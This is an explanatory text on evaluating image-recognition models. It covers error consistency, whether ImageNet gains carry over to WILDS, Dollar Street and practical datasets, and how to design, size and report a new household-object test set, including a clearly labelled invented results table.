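Two observers with the same accuracy may fail on different images. Error consistency, the measure that Li and colleagues used to compare people and models on LAION-C, can detect this because it corrects for accuracy. If two observers have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right or both wrong on a share of images equal to

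$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

If the observed share is *c*ₒ, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_o - c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose a person and a model each misclassify 100 of 1,000 images. Both are 90% accurate, however many of their mistakes fall on the same images. If their errors were independent, we would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 82% of the images. If 10 of their mistakes fall on the same images, the observed share is also 82%, and κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is zero. If 50 do, the observed share is 90% and κ is 0.44.

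People don't agree perfectly with each other. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives about 0.39 as the typical consistency between two people on a standard set of altered images, which is a more realistic target for a model than 1. According to Vasudevan and colleagues, Geirhos and colleagues had earlier found that convolutional networks make very similar mistakes to one another, but that their consistency with people is only slightly above zero.

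Near the top of a benchmark, there may be too few mistakes to estimate κ reliably. If two observers each misclassify 10 of 1,000 images, a single shared mistake raises κ from just below zero to 0.09. Wrong labels also distort κ. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, two perfect recognizers would both score 90% and be marked wrong on the same images, so κ would be 1 even though neither had made a mistake.

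## Do gains on benchmarks carry over to other places and uses?

Someone who picks the model with the best ImageNet score to sort wildlife photographs is assuming that the score has predictive validity, meaning that it forecasts performance in that use. Checking this takes several models, each with a benchmark score *x* and a score *y* in the target use. Spearman's rank correlation measures whether the two scores put the models in the same order. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, and there are *m* models with no ties, it is

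$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

The slope of a fitted line measures how many points in the target use go with one point on the benchmark:

$$b = \frac{\sum (x-\bar x)(y-\bar y)}{\sum (x-\bar x)^2}$$

Rank correlation and slope can give very different impressions of whether benchmark gains carry over. Suppose four models score 70%, 75%, 80% and 85% on a benchmark, and 60.0%, 60.1%, 60.2% and 60.3% in use. The rank correlation is 1, so the best model on the benchmark is also the best in use. But the slope of accuracy in use against benchmark accuracy is only 0.02, so a 15-point gain on the benchmark came with a gain of just 0.3 points in use.

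### Holding out whole hospitals and cameras

The target score should come from the kind of place where people will use the model. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists in several fields to build *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets based on changes that affect deployed models. For the six image datasets, they usually reserved whole hospitals, cameras, countries or years for testing instead of splitting the images at random.

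| Task | New in the test images | Measure | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 48 cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | One hospital | Accuracy (%) | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Genetic treatments of cells | Experimental batches | Accuracy (%) | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Ears of wheat in fields | Countries | Accuracy (%) | 63.3 | 49.6 |
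| Land use from satellites | Years from 2016 on | Accuracy in the worst region (%) | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Household wealth from satellites | Countries | Correlation with surveys | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The tumour dataset, Camelyon17, has 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into about 450,000 small patches, and the model classifies each patch separately. They trained on patches from three hospitals, used the fourth to choose settings and tested on the fifth. The 93.2% was measured on held-out patches from the 30 training slides. A random split of all the patches would also have put patches from every slide and hospital in both the training and test sets, so it would probably have given a similar figure and hidden the 23-point drop. The original Camelyon17 challenge also took both its training and test slides from all five hospitals.

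Some of that drop could have occurred because the fifth hospital's slides are harder for any model. Let *A*(*P*→*Q*) be the accuracy on images from *Q* of a model trained on images from *P*. The drop then has two parts:

$$A(P{\to}P)-A(P{\to}Q)=\underbrace{A(P{\to}P)-A(Q{\to}Q)}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}+\underbrace{A(Q{\to}Q)-A(P{\to}Q)}_{\text{cost of unfamiliarity}}$$

Measuring the second part exactly would require as many training images from the new hospital as from the old ones. Koh and colleagues approximated it by moving one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so unfamiliarity explains about 12 points of the drop, with a standard error of nearly four. They expect that more slides would have raised accuracy further. The rest of the drop could come from harder slides, or from the advantage a model has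 when it is tested on patches from slides used in training.

The test has 85,054 patches, so the sampling error for this hospital is only about 0.2 points, but all the patches come from that one hospital. The same models averaged 84.9% at the fourth hospital, which had an advantage because it was used to choose the settings. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth hospital for the test because its patches looked the most unusual. For predicting accuracy at a sixth hospital, the effective sample size is therefore closer to two hospitals than to 85,054 patches.

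The size of a drop also depends on the measure. On the camera-trap photographs, average accuracy was 75.7% at familiar cameras and 71.6% at new ones, a much smaller drop than the 16 points in macro F1. Macro F1 gives every species equal weight, whereas average accuracy gives every photograph equal weight, and about a third of the photographs contain no animal. An ecologist looking for endangered species would notice the larger drop, but someone who only wants to discard empty photographs might not.

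WILDS can't show how often such drops happen, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets that had them. They left out several others in which the change of conditions made little difference, including one on recognising objects seen from cars in different locations.

For medical images, some researchers call a test set from a different hospital the gold standard, but add that not every study has one because data from several hospitals is hard to get. Even this test uses stored images, so it doesn't show whether staff at a new clinic will prepare slides the same way, or what they will do when the model is wrong. Answering those questions requires observing a model in use, which neither WILDS nor the studies of ImageNet and household photographs discussed next did.

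### ImageNet progress on practical tasks

A newer network might also fail to help because the task has changed. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, took 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 56.5% to 83.4% and fine-tuned each on six datasets collected for practical purposes. Across the whole range, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on these datasets. The table covers only networks above 70% on ImageNet and gives every measure on a scale from 0 to 100.

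| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Disease in cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use from satellites | 0.05 | 0.00 |

A network that scores ten points higher on ImageNet would be expected to score about three points higher on the proteins, one point higher on the animals and at most half a point higher on the others. None of the correlations is clearly different from zero, since even with all 19 networks a correlation would have to exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant. But a sample this small could miss a moderate correlation.

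Scores might level off because a task has little room left for improvement. This is nearly the case for the satellite images, on which every network above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%. Scores on the eye scans could still improve, since stronger colour changes and geometric distortions during training raised them by about three points. At a slope of 0.01, an equal gain from better ImageNet accuracy would require a 300-point increase on a 100-point scale.

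In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues found that better ImageNet models consistently did better on 12 other datasets, all taken from the web. Fang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and also found a strong correlation, so their training procedure is unlikely to explain why the two studies' results differ. They suspect that ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on other web datasets well because the images have similar origins.

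These experiments test a change of task more than a change of place. Fang and colleagues split most of the datasets at random, and their camera-trap test used the same locations as the training images. A network whose higher ImageNet score did not improve its accuracy in these tests could also lose accuracy at a new site.

### Household objects around the world

Photographs from other countries can test whether gains in object recognition carry over to new places while the task stays the same. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) ran 98 models on two such collections. Dollar Street has about 38,000 photographs of household items from 54 countries, and GeoDE has 61,000 photographs of 40 kinds of object from six regions. They compared progress on Dollar Street with progress on the usual shifted versions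 of ImageNet.

| Test set | Points gained per ImageNet point | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| ImageNetV2 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| ObjectNet | 1.46 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.37 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.50 | 0.74 |

Richards and colleagues conclude that progress on the standard test sets has been about 2.5 times as fast as on the geographic ones. This ratio compares slopes, so it doesn't measure how well one score predicts the other. By R², ImageNet accuracy predicts Dollar Street scores slightly better than it predicts ObjectNet scores, and much better than scores on drawings.

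Part of the difference in slope may come from scoring. Scoring ImageNet-trained models on Dollar Street requires matching the two datasets' class names. The matching that Richards and colleagues used accepts only "manufactured home" for "home", "toyshop" for "toys", and "passenger car", which in ImageNet means a railway carriage, for "car". If bad matches make a share *q* of the photographs impossible to answer correctly, both the highest possible score and the slope shrink by a factor of 1 − *q*. To explain the whole difference, *q* would have to be 63%, which would lower a slope of 1.44, the average for the last three test sets in the table, to 0.53.

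GeoDE's matching is much looser than Dollar Street's. It accepts 17 kinds of vehicle as "car" and more than 20 breeds as "dog". This looser matching may help explain why one ImageNet-trained network scored 65.4% on GeoDE and only 23.5% on Dollar Street.

Low accuracy on a harder test set also flattens the line relating its scores to ImageNet scores when both are plotted as percentages. Suppose two models score 60% and 85% on ImageNet, and the harder set lowers both scores by the same amount on the probit scale. If the weaker model scores 30% on the harder set, the stronger one scores 60%, and the slope is 1.2. If the weaker model scores 10%, the stronger one scores 31%, and the slope is only 0.8.

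### Gaps between regions and incomes

Comparing regions within Dollar Street avoids some of these problems, because the same names and matching apply to every region. On average, ResNets were 14.5 points more accurate on photographs from Europe than on those from Africa, and the best CLIP model was 17.0 points more accurate. On GeoDE, the gaps were 5.0 points for ResNets and 6.5 points for the best CLIP model. Neither larger networks nor more training data clearly reduced them.

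Richards and colleagues also report that Dollar Street's accuracy gap between European and African photographs more than tripled from the weakest to the best models. Measuring the gap in percentage points would produce some widening even if the relative difficulty of the two regions stayed the same. If European photographs are always half a probit easier, a model that scores 5% on African photographs has a gap of 7.6 points, and one that scores 20% has a gap of 16.6. The wider gap still affects the people whose belongings a model fails to recognise, but it doesn't show that newer models have become more specialised in European homes.

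Accuracy gaps between income levels are even larger. *SigLIP 2* (2025) compares Google's image-text models across household income levels on Dollar Street. The largest gap between two levels was 28 to 31 points for the SigLIP 2 models, slightly less than for the earlier SigLIP models. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) found gaps of over 50 points for some classes, although selecting the most extreme classes and groups exaggerates chance differences.

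The cause of the gaps is less clear. Bell and colleagues found that penalising models for using signs of the region as a shortcut to the label helped little on Dollar Street, and they conclude that shortcuts are not a main source of the dataset's difficulty. The models may instead have seen too few stoves or toilets of the kinds found in poorer homes.

Retraining on more varied photographs helps. Richards and colleagues retrained the last layer of one network on part of Dollar Street and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the gap between regions fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. Much of the rise in accuracy could come from learning Dollar Street's class names. The same network also improved on GeoDE, from 65.4% to 77.0%, and its gap there fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points. The improvement on GeoDE is better evidence that the network learned something about the objects, though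 a shorter list of possible answers may also have helped.

### Perception Encoder on Dollar Street

In 2025, Meta's largest Perception Encoder scored 85.4% on ImageNet and 62.3% on a version of Dollar Street with 58 classes. The two tests contain different objects and offer different lists of names, so the 23-point difference does not measure how much accuracy the model loses in moving from web photos to photos of people's homes. Choosing among 58 names should be easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000, but Dollar Street's names can be vague or overlap. The 96-class list used by Richards and colleagues includes "source of light", "reading light" and "light source in kitchen". It also includes both "couch" and "sofa", so a model that recognises a sofa can still pick the wrong name.

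Researchers also use the name "Dollar Street" for different tests. *No Filter* (2024) describes a collection with about the same number of photographs, covering 289 items from 63 countries. Without retraining, Google's SigLIP 2 g-opt scored 57.2% on Dollar Street in its own paper, 59.3% on the 58-class version, and 95.7% on GeoDE. Depending on the dataset, someone could report that the model almost always works around the world or that it fails about four times in ten. As with ObjectNet, a fair comparison with ImageNet would need shared classes and a single list of names.

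Comparing models on the same version is safer. Bolya and colleagues tested seven web-trained models on Dollar Street and on iNaturalist, a large set of wildlife photographs.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | Dollar Street, 58 classes (%) | iNaturalist 2017 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 B | 78.2 | 55.9 | 16.9 |
| Perception Encoder B | 78.4 | 52.1 | 25.9 |
| SigLIP 2 L | 83.1 | 57.6 | 26.7 |
| InternVL-C | 83.2 | 58.2 | 19.4 |
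| Perception Encoder L | 83.5 | 59.6 | 35.3 |
| SigLIP 2 g-opt | 85.0 | 59.3 | 31.5 |
| Perception Encoder G | 85.4 | 62.3 | 41.1 |

These figures give a rank correlation of 0.93 between ImageNet and Dollar Street, and ObjectNet predicts the models' order on Dollar Street equally well. The slope against ImageNet is 0.97, nearly twice what Richards and colleagues found with other models and another list of classes. Seven models from three families are too few to estimate the slope reliably, but the difference shows that it depends on more than the two datasets.

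For iNaturalist the rank correlation is still 0.86, but relying on it could lead to a poor choice of model. InternVL-C scores 4.8 points higher than Perception Encoder B on ImageNet but 6.5 points lower on wildlife.

### Why general accuracy still matters

Progress on ImageNet has brought some gains elsewhere, despite the low slopes. In the experiments by Fang and colleagues, the networks with the lowest ImageNet accuracy were usually worse on practical tasks too, and even recent networks brought gains on camera-trap photographs and proteins. The protein gains are surprising because microscope images look nothing like ImageNet's photographs. A large CLIP model, trained on web data and then further on each task, beat the ImageNet-trained networks on four of the six tasks. In the study by Richards and colleagues, accuracy in Africa improved at a little over half the rate in Europe. The lines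 Miller and colleagues fitted to results on satellite and wildlife photographs also show that higher accuracy carried over to new conditions.

Most of this evidence comes from comparing weak models with strong ones. A buyer usually has to choose among strong models, where ImageNet scores are much less useful for predicting performance elsewhere. If six candidates all score between 83% and 85% on ImageNet, testing them on a few hundred labelled images from the intended site will probably be more informative than their ImageNet ranking.

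When no such images are available, results on other practical tasks may be the next best guide. Fang and colleagues tried to predict each network's score on one of their datasets from its ImageNet accuracy and its average score on the other five. Adding the average improved the prediction significantly for every dataset except the satellite images, where almost all the networks scored close to 100%.

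## How should a new test set be designed?

Suppose a company is choosing between two models for a home robot that has to recognise 100 kinds of household object. The models have similar ImageNet scores, and those scores are weak evidence of which will do better in customers' homes, so the company decides to build its own test.

### Stating the claim

Before taking photographs, the team should write down the conclusion it wants the scores to support. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* offers a template, in which the conclusion describes the amount of a concept in a population of instances. The robot team might write: "In occupied homes in three named cities, with listed objects placed in random rooms and positions, model A names the object correctly more often than model B."

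"Names the object correctly" still needs a definition. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish between a broad idea, its explicit definition, the instrument that measures it and the individual measurements. They argue that machine-learning researchers tend to skip the explicit definition. Here, the team decides to mark the object with a box, offer the model 100 names and count only its first answer. Finding every object in a cluttered kitchen would need a different test.

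Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, list five kinds of validity to check before accepting a claim. For the robot, they become these questions:

- **Content:** Do the classes and photographs cover what the robot will encounter?
- **Criterion:** Does a higher score forecast something the company cares about, such as fetching the right object?
- **Construct:** If the claim is about an abstract ability, does the score measure that ability?
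- **External:** Does the result hold in other homes and cities?
- **Consequential:** What will people do because of the score?

How much evidence each question needs depends on the claim. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues consider three claims about ImageNet: that models can learn to predict its labels, that they learn features useful for other tasks, and that they understand what they see. The third claim needs much more evidence, because classification does not test abilities such as spatial reasoning. The robot team's claim is close to the first kind, so the team's main concerns are content and external validity. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues do not specify in their framework how much evidence is enough, and they call their own grades subjective.

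Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, break the reasoning from a score to a conclusion into steps with different requirements. Generalising to more photographs of the same kind requires test images that are independent of the models, randomly sampled and numerous enough. Extrapolating to other datasets requires evidence that performance is stable across them, and deciding what to buy requires a score that reflects the consequences of errors. They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about models' rankings better than about their absolute accuracy. But Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt found that ImageNet accuracy barely predicted how strong models ranked on practical tasks, so even a ranking needs checking in the intended setting.

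The claim also covers only naming objects. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that recognising a new cup is not enough to determine how to grip it.

### Homes, conditions and classes

The target population is the homes where the company expects to sell the robot. People who volunteer may have tidier homes than those who refuse, and may tidy up before a photographer arrives. The team can set quotas for housing type and income, pay participants, ask them not to tidy, and record how many people refuse, but it can't remove this bias completely.

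The team counts a home as unfamiliar if neither model has trained on pictures of it. The company can check this for its own training photographs, but has to assume it for a web-trained model whose data is undisclosed. An unfamiliar home may still contain the same mass-produced mug as thousands of other homes, so the team records brands where it can.

Next, the team lists the nuisance factors and decides what to do about each.

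| Factor | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Room (four) and position (upright, on its side, upside down) | Cross them | The team wants to measure their separate and combined effects |
| Camera angle, distance and spot in the room | Randomize | There are too many possibilities to cross |
| Lighting | Randomize whether the lamps are on; record brightness | Nobody can assign the weather |
| Clutter and partly hidden objects | Record | Staged clutter might look artificial |
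| Camera | Fix | The claim concerns this robot's camera |

The team chooses classes by surveying which portable objects people own and would ask a robot to find. It merges names that people use interchangeably, such as "couch" and "sofa" in Dollar Street, and writes a definition for each class. Choosing only objects that existing models recognise well, or only those they miss, would bias the comparison.

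### How many photographs?

Both models see the same photographs, so only those that exactly one model gets right can separate them. Suppose this happens on 15% of photographs, with only A right on 9% and only B right on 6%. A is then three points more accurate. Let *p* be the share on which exactly one is right and δ the difference in accuracy. The number of independent photographs needed is approximately

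$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(p-\delta^2)}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.15-0.0009)}{0.0009} \approx 1{,}300$$

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 is for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If each model were tested on different photographs, and both were about 80% accurate, the calculation would be

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.0009} \approx 2{,}800 \text{ per model}$$

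Testing both models on the same photographs reduces the number needed from 5,600 to 1,300. The size of the reduction depends on how often exactly one model is right, which a small pilot can estimate. If that happens on 20% of photographs instead of 15%, the team needs about 1,740. Detecting a one-point difference in accuracy at the 15% rate would take nearly 12,000.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend estimating statistical power by simulation before collecting data. The team would simulate many test sets using the assumed accuracy difference and disagreement rate, analyse each one, and count how often the difference is significant. They warn that a test with too little power misses real improvements and exaggerates those it finds. For two language test sets of about 1,700 and 1,800 examples, they estimated that a new model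 would need to gain 1.6 and 1.0 points, respectively, for adequate power, but published claims of improvement averaged about 0.6 points on each.

These calculations treat photographs as independent, but those from one home share furniture, lamps and a photographer. If a home contributes *m* photographs, and the differences between the two models' results have a correlation of ρ within homes, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

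$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1+(8-1)\times 0.05 = 1.35$$

With eight photographs per home, the team needs about 1,755. It rounds this to 1,760, from 220 homes.

The assumed correlation of 0.05 could be too low. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) reports a language test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error of one model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. When two models are compared, some of the shared difficulty cancels out, since a dark home may lower both scores. But if the correlation were 0.2, the robot team would need 390 homes.

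Taking more photographs in each home reduces the number of homes needed, up to a point. The costs below assume $20 to recruit each home and $1 per photograph.

| Photographs per home | Homes | Photographs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 | 1,300 | $27,300 |
| 8 | 220 | 1,760 | $6,160 |
| 20 | 127 | 2,540 | $5,080 |
| 50 | 90 | 4,500 | $6,300 |

With a correlation of 0.05, the test set would need at least 65 homes, however many photographs were taken in each. Twenty per home is the cheapest of these options. The team still chooses eight, because having more homes gives more protection if the correlation is higher than expected. At a correlation of 0.2, the 1,760 photographs taken at eight per home would be worth about 730 independent ones, while the 2,540 taken at twenty per home would be worth about 530.

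### Judging each room or position separately

The 1,760 photographs are enough for one overall comparison, but not for detecting a three-point difference within each room. A home with eight photographs has two of each room, so the design effect within a room is 1.05. Each room would therefore need about 1,365 photographs, for a total of 5,460 from 683 homes.

Running four tests also makes a false alarm more likely. Dividing the 5% significance level by four controls this, but raises the total to about 7,800 photographs. Testing each of the 12 combinations of room and position separately would take about 15,600 photographs, even at the ordinary 5% level. Testing each of the 100 classes separately at that level would take 130,000.

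The team can't afford this, so it treats the overall comparison as its main result and the room scores as estimates. With 440 photographs per room, it has 80% power to detect a difference of about five points in one room. If a failure in bathrooms would be especially serious, the team could take extra photographs there and give each one less weight in the overall average.

### Collecting and checking the photographs

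Each home receives requests for eight different classes, two in each room. Rotating the positions from home to home covers all 12 combinations of room and position twice in every three homes. Each class appears in 17 or 18 homes. Each physical object appears only once, so that several views of one unusual kettle don't determine the score for kettles. Photographs used to tune the models must come from other homes.

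Many homes will lack some of the requested objects. When an object is missing, the team sends the request to a similar home in the same city and records the change. If collectors substituted common objects instead, the test would contain too few rare ones.

After the test photograph, the collector takes a clear reference picture of the same object, upright and in good light. Two checkers use the reference picture to confirm the label, and reject a test photograph only if it shows the wrong object or breaks the instructions. They keep photographs in which the object is dark or difficult to recognise. The team publishes rejection rates by room and position, because unequal rejection can undo the randomization. If the team selects photographs by annotators' votes, it should describe the selected set using fresh votes, to avoid the matching bias in ImageNetV2.

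Five other people then name the object without seeing the reference picture, using the same box and list of names as the models. At ten seconds an answer, this takes about 24 hours of work in total. Their answers measure human accuracy and help identify photographs that may not contain enough information to name the object. The team keeps those photographs in the main score, as planned, and also reports accuracy without them.

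To look for shortcuts, the team covers each marked object with a square of fixed size, trains a classifier on what remains, and tests it only on photographs from homes not used in training. With 100 equally common classes, random guessing would get about 18 of the 1,760 photographs right. More than about 26 correct would suggest that the surroundings help predict the class. A second classifier, trained only on file size, brightness and collector, can detect clues left by the collection process. Neither check can rule out a shortcut that the classifiers are too weak to find.

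New photographs that nobody has posted online can't be in a model's existing training data, but that data may include other pictures of the same products, or of the same rooms if participants have posted them. The team can search public web collections for close matches, but not a company's private training data.

### Fixing the analysis and reporting the results

Before running either model on the photographs, the team writes down the main comparison, the class names, the rules for excluding photographs and the method for calculating intervals. Otherwise, it could try several lists of class names or exclusion rules and keep the one that favours the model it prefers. It can still run other analyses afterwards, as long as it labels them as exploratory.

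The 95% intervals in the invented results below assume a within-home correlation of 0.05. With real data, Miller's formula for clustered standard errors would estimate this correlation from the results.

| Room | Model A (%) | Model B (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 86 ± 3.3 | 83 ± 3.6 | +3 ± 3.7 |
| Living room | 85 ± 3.4 | 82 ± 3.7 | +3 ± 3.7 |
| Bedroom | 82 ± 3.7 | 78 ± 4.0 | +4 ± 3.7 |
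| Bathroom | 71 ± 4.3 | 69 ± 4.4 | +2 ± 3.7 |
| All rooms | 81 ± 2.1 | 78 ± 2.2 | +3 ± 2.1 |

The intervals for the two overall accuracies overlap, but the interval for their difference excludes zero. This is because many of the same photographs are hard for both models, and the paired comparison removes that shared variation. The results are consistent with A having the same three-point advantage in every room, so they don't show that A is better only in bedrooms, even though the difference is significant only there.

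Both models do much worse in bathrooms, which a single average would hide. The team should therefore publish results for the worst room and position, with the number of photographs in each. For a robot that acts only when the model's confidence is high, the team should also report how often confidence is too low for the robot to act and how often the model is wrong despite high confidence.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviewed 52 studies of evaluation practice and found agreement that reporting is a weak point. Besides the robot test's scores, readers need to know what training data the team assumed, how it recruited homes and what it did not test. The test doesn't cover other cities or cameras, for example, or measure how often a model would give a listed name to an unlisted object.

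### Does the average represent its parts?

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called Harmony for how well an average score represents the parts of a benchmark. Suppose part *i* contains a share *wᵢ* of the examples, and the model has accuracy *aᵢ* on it and μ overall. Each of the *k* parts gets a weight that shrinks as its accuracy moves away from the average:

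$$q_i = \frac{w_i\,e^{-((a_i-\mu)/b)^2}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-((a_j-\mu)/b)^2}}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i \log q_i$$

*H* is 1 when the weights are equal and near 0 when one part has almost all the weight. The scale *b* is 1.48 times the median distance of the parts' accuracies from their median, with a minimum of two points.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested 36 models on 19 multiple-choice language benchmarks and found that the benchmarks differed widely in Harmony. When they removed questions that were too similar to others, accuracy stayed fairly stable on high-Harmony benchmarks but shifted on low-Harmony ones, such as PubMedQA, a medical test. They did not study vision benchmarks, but Harmony can be computed for those too, because the formula uses only the size of each part and the accuracy on it. The average accuracy in every row below is 81%.

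| Accuracy in the four rooms (%) | Share of photographs (%) | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| 86, 85, 82, 71 (model A) | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.44 |
| 83, 82, 80, 79 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.97 |
| 96, 86, 76, 66 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.93 |
| 81, 81, 81, 81 | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.68 |

Harmony flags model A's weakness in bathrooms. But it is nearly as high for a model whose accuracy varies by 30 points between rooms as for one whose accuracy varies by four, because *b* grows with the spread. In the last row, accuracy is the same in every room, yet Harmony is low because most photographs come from one room. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend reporting Harmony alongside accuracy and intend it to complement a breakdown by part. With only four rooms, the breakdown is short enough to publish and much easier to interpret than Harmony.

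Even when accuracy is reported for every condition, designers still have to decide how much each condition should count toward the overall score. Suppose a model recognises 90% of upright objects, 70% of those on their side and 50% of those upside down. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its average accuracy is 70%. If 85% of the objects in real homes are upright, 12% are on their side and 3% are upside down, its expected accuracy there is 86.4%. The equal average is better for comparing models across conditions, and the average weighted by real-world frequency is better for predicting accuracy in use.

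The team can estimate the weights by having collectors note each object's original room and position before moving it. The weighted average depends mostly on the upright third of the photographs, which tends to make it less precise than an equal average. The loss is small in this example because accuracy on upright objects is high and so has less sampling error. The weighted average is about as precise as an equal average from 90% as many photographs. Weighting adjusts only for conditions the team recorded.

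### Cost, privacy and hidden images

Photographs of homes can show faces, letters, medicines and valuables. Blurring them protects the residents, but it may also hide the object or leave a clue to its class. The team therefore asks collectors to clear private items from the frame before taking the photograph, and blurs whatever they miss. Excluding every home with children or visible medicines would protect privacy better but make the sample less representative of the robot's customers. Residents should be able to agree to private testing without agreeing to publication.

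A public test set lets other researchers correct labels and study errors, as they have done with ImageNet. But developers can also tune models on the images or accidentally include them in training data. Keeping the test images and labels hidden reduces both risks and protects residents better, but outsiders have to trust the labels, and someone has to run the evaluations for years. If a company won't share its model, the team has to send the photographs to the company's servers, where they may not stay secret.

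A hidden test set also helps only if researchers use it. ImageNet's documentation card in *Eval Factsheets* (2025) lists a test set with withheld labels, but most papers reported accuracy on the public validation images instead.

The robot team keeps the photographs from the 220 homes hidden and publishes photographs from another 55 homes whose residents agree. Developers can use these 440 public photographs to understand the task and find labelling mistakes. If a model scores much higher on the public photographs than on the hidden ones, it may have trained on the public ones. For one model with 80% accuracy, the difference between the two scores has a 95% interval of about ±5 points, so this check would miss a small gain from such training.

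### Planning the replacement

Even hidden images become a less reliable test as developers submit models and adjust them in response to the scores. Household objects also change over time. The team therefore budgets to collect images from 220 new homes every two years, and keeps its instructions, recruitment rules and collection app so that it can repeat the procedure.

A new set will never be exactly as hard as the old one, so the team stores several models and runs them on both. If these unchanged models average three points less on the new photographs, the new set is harder, and a new model's lower score on it does not mean that models have become worse. Old scores should be labeled with the version of the test set they came from. Once a set is retired and the residents have agreed to publication, the team can release its photographs so that outsiders can check the labels and the earlier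 results.
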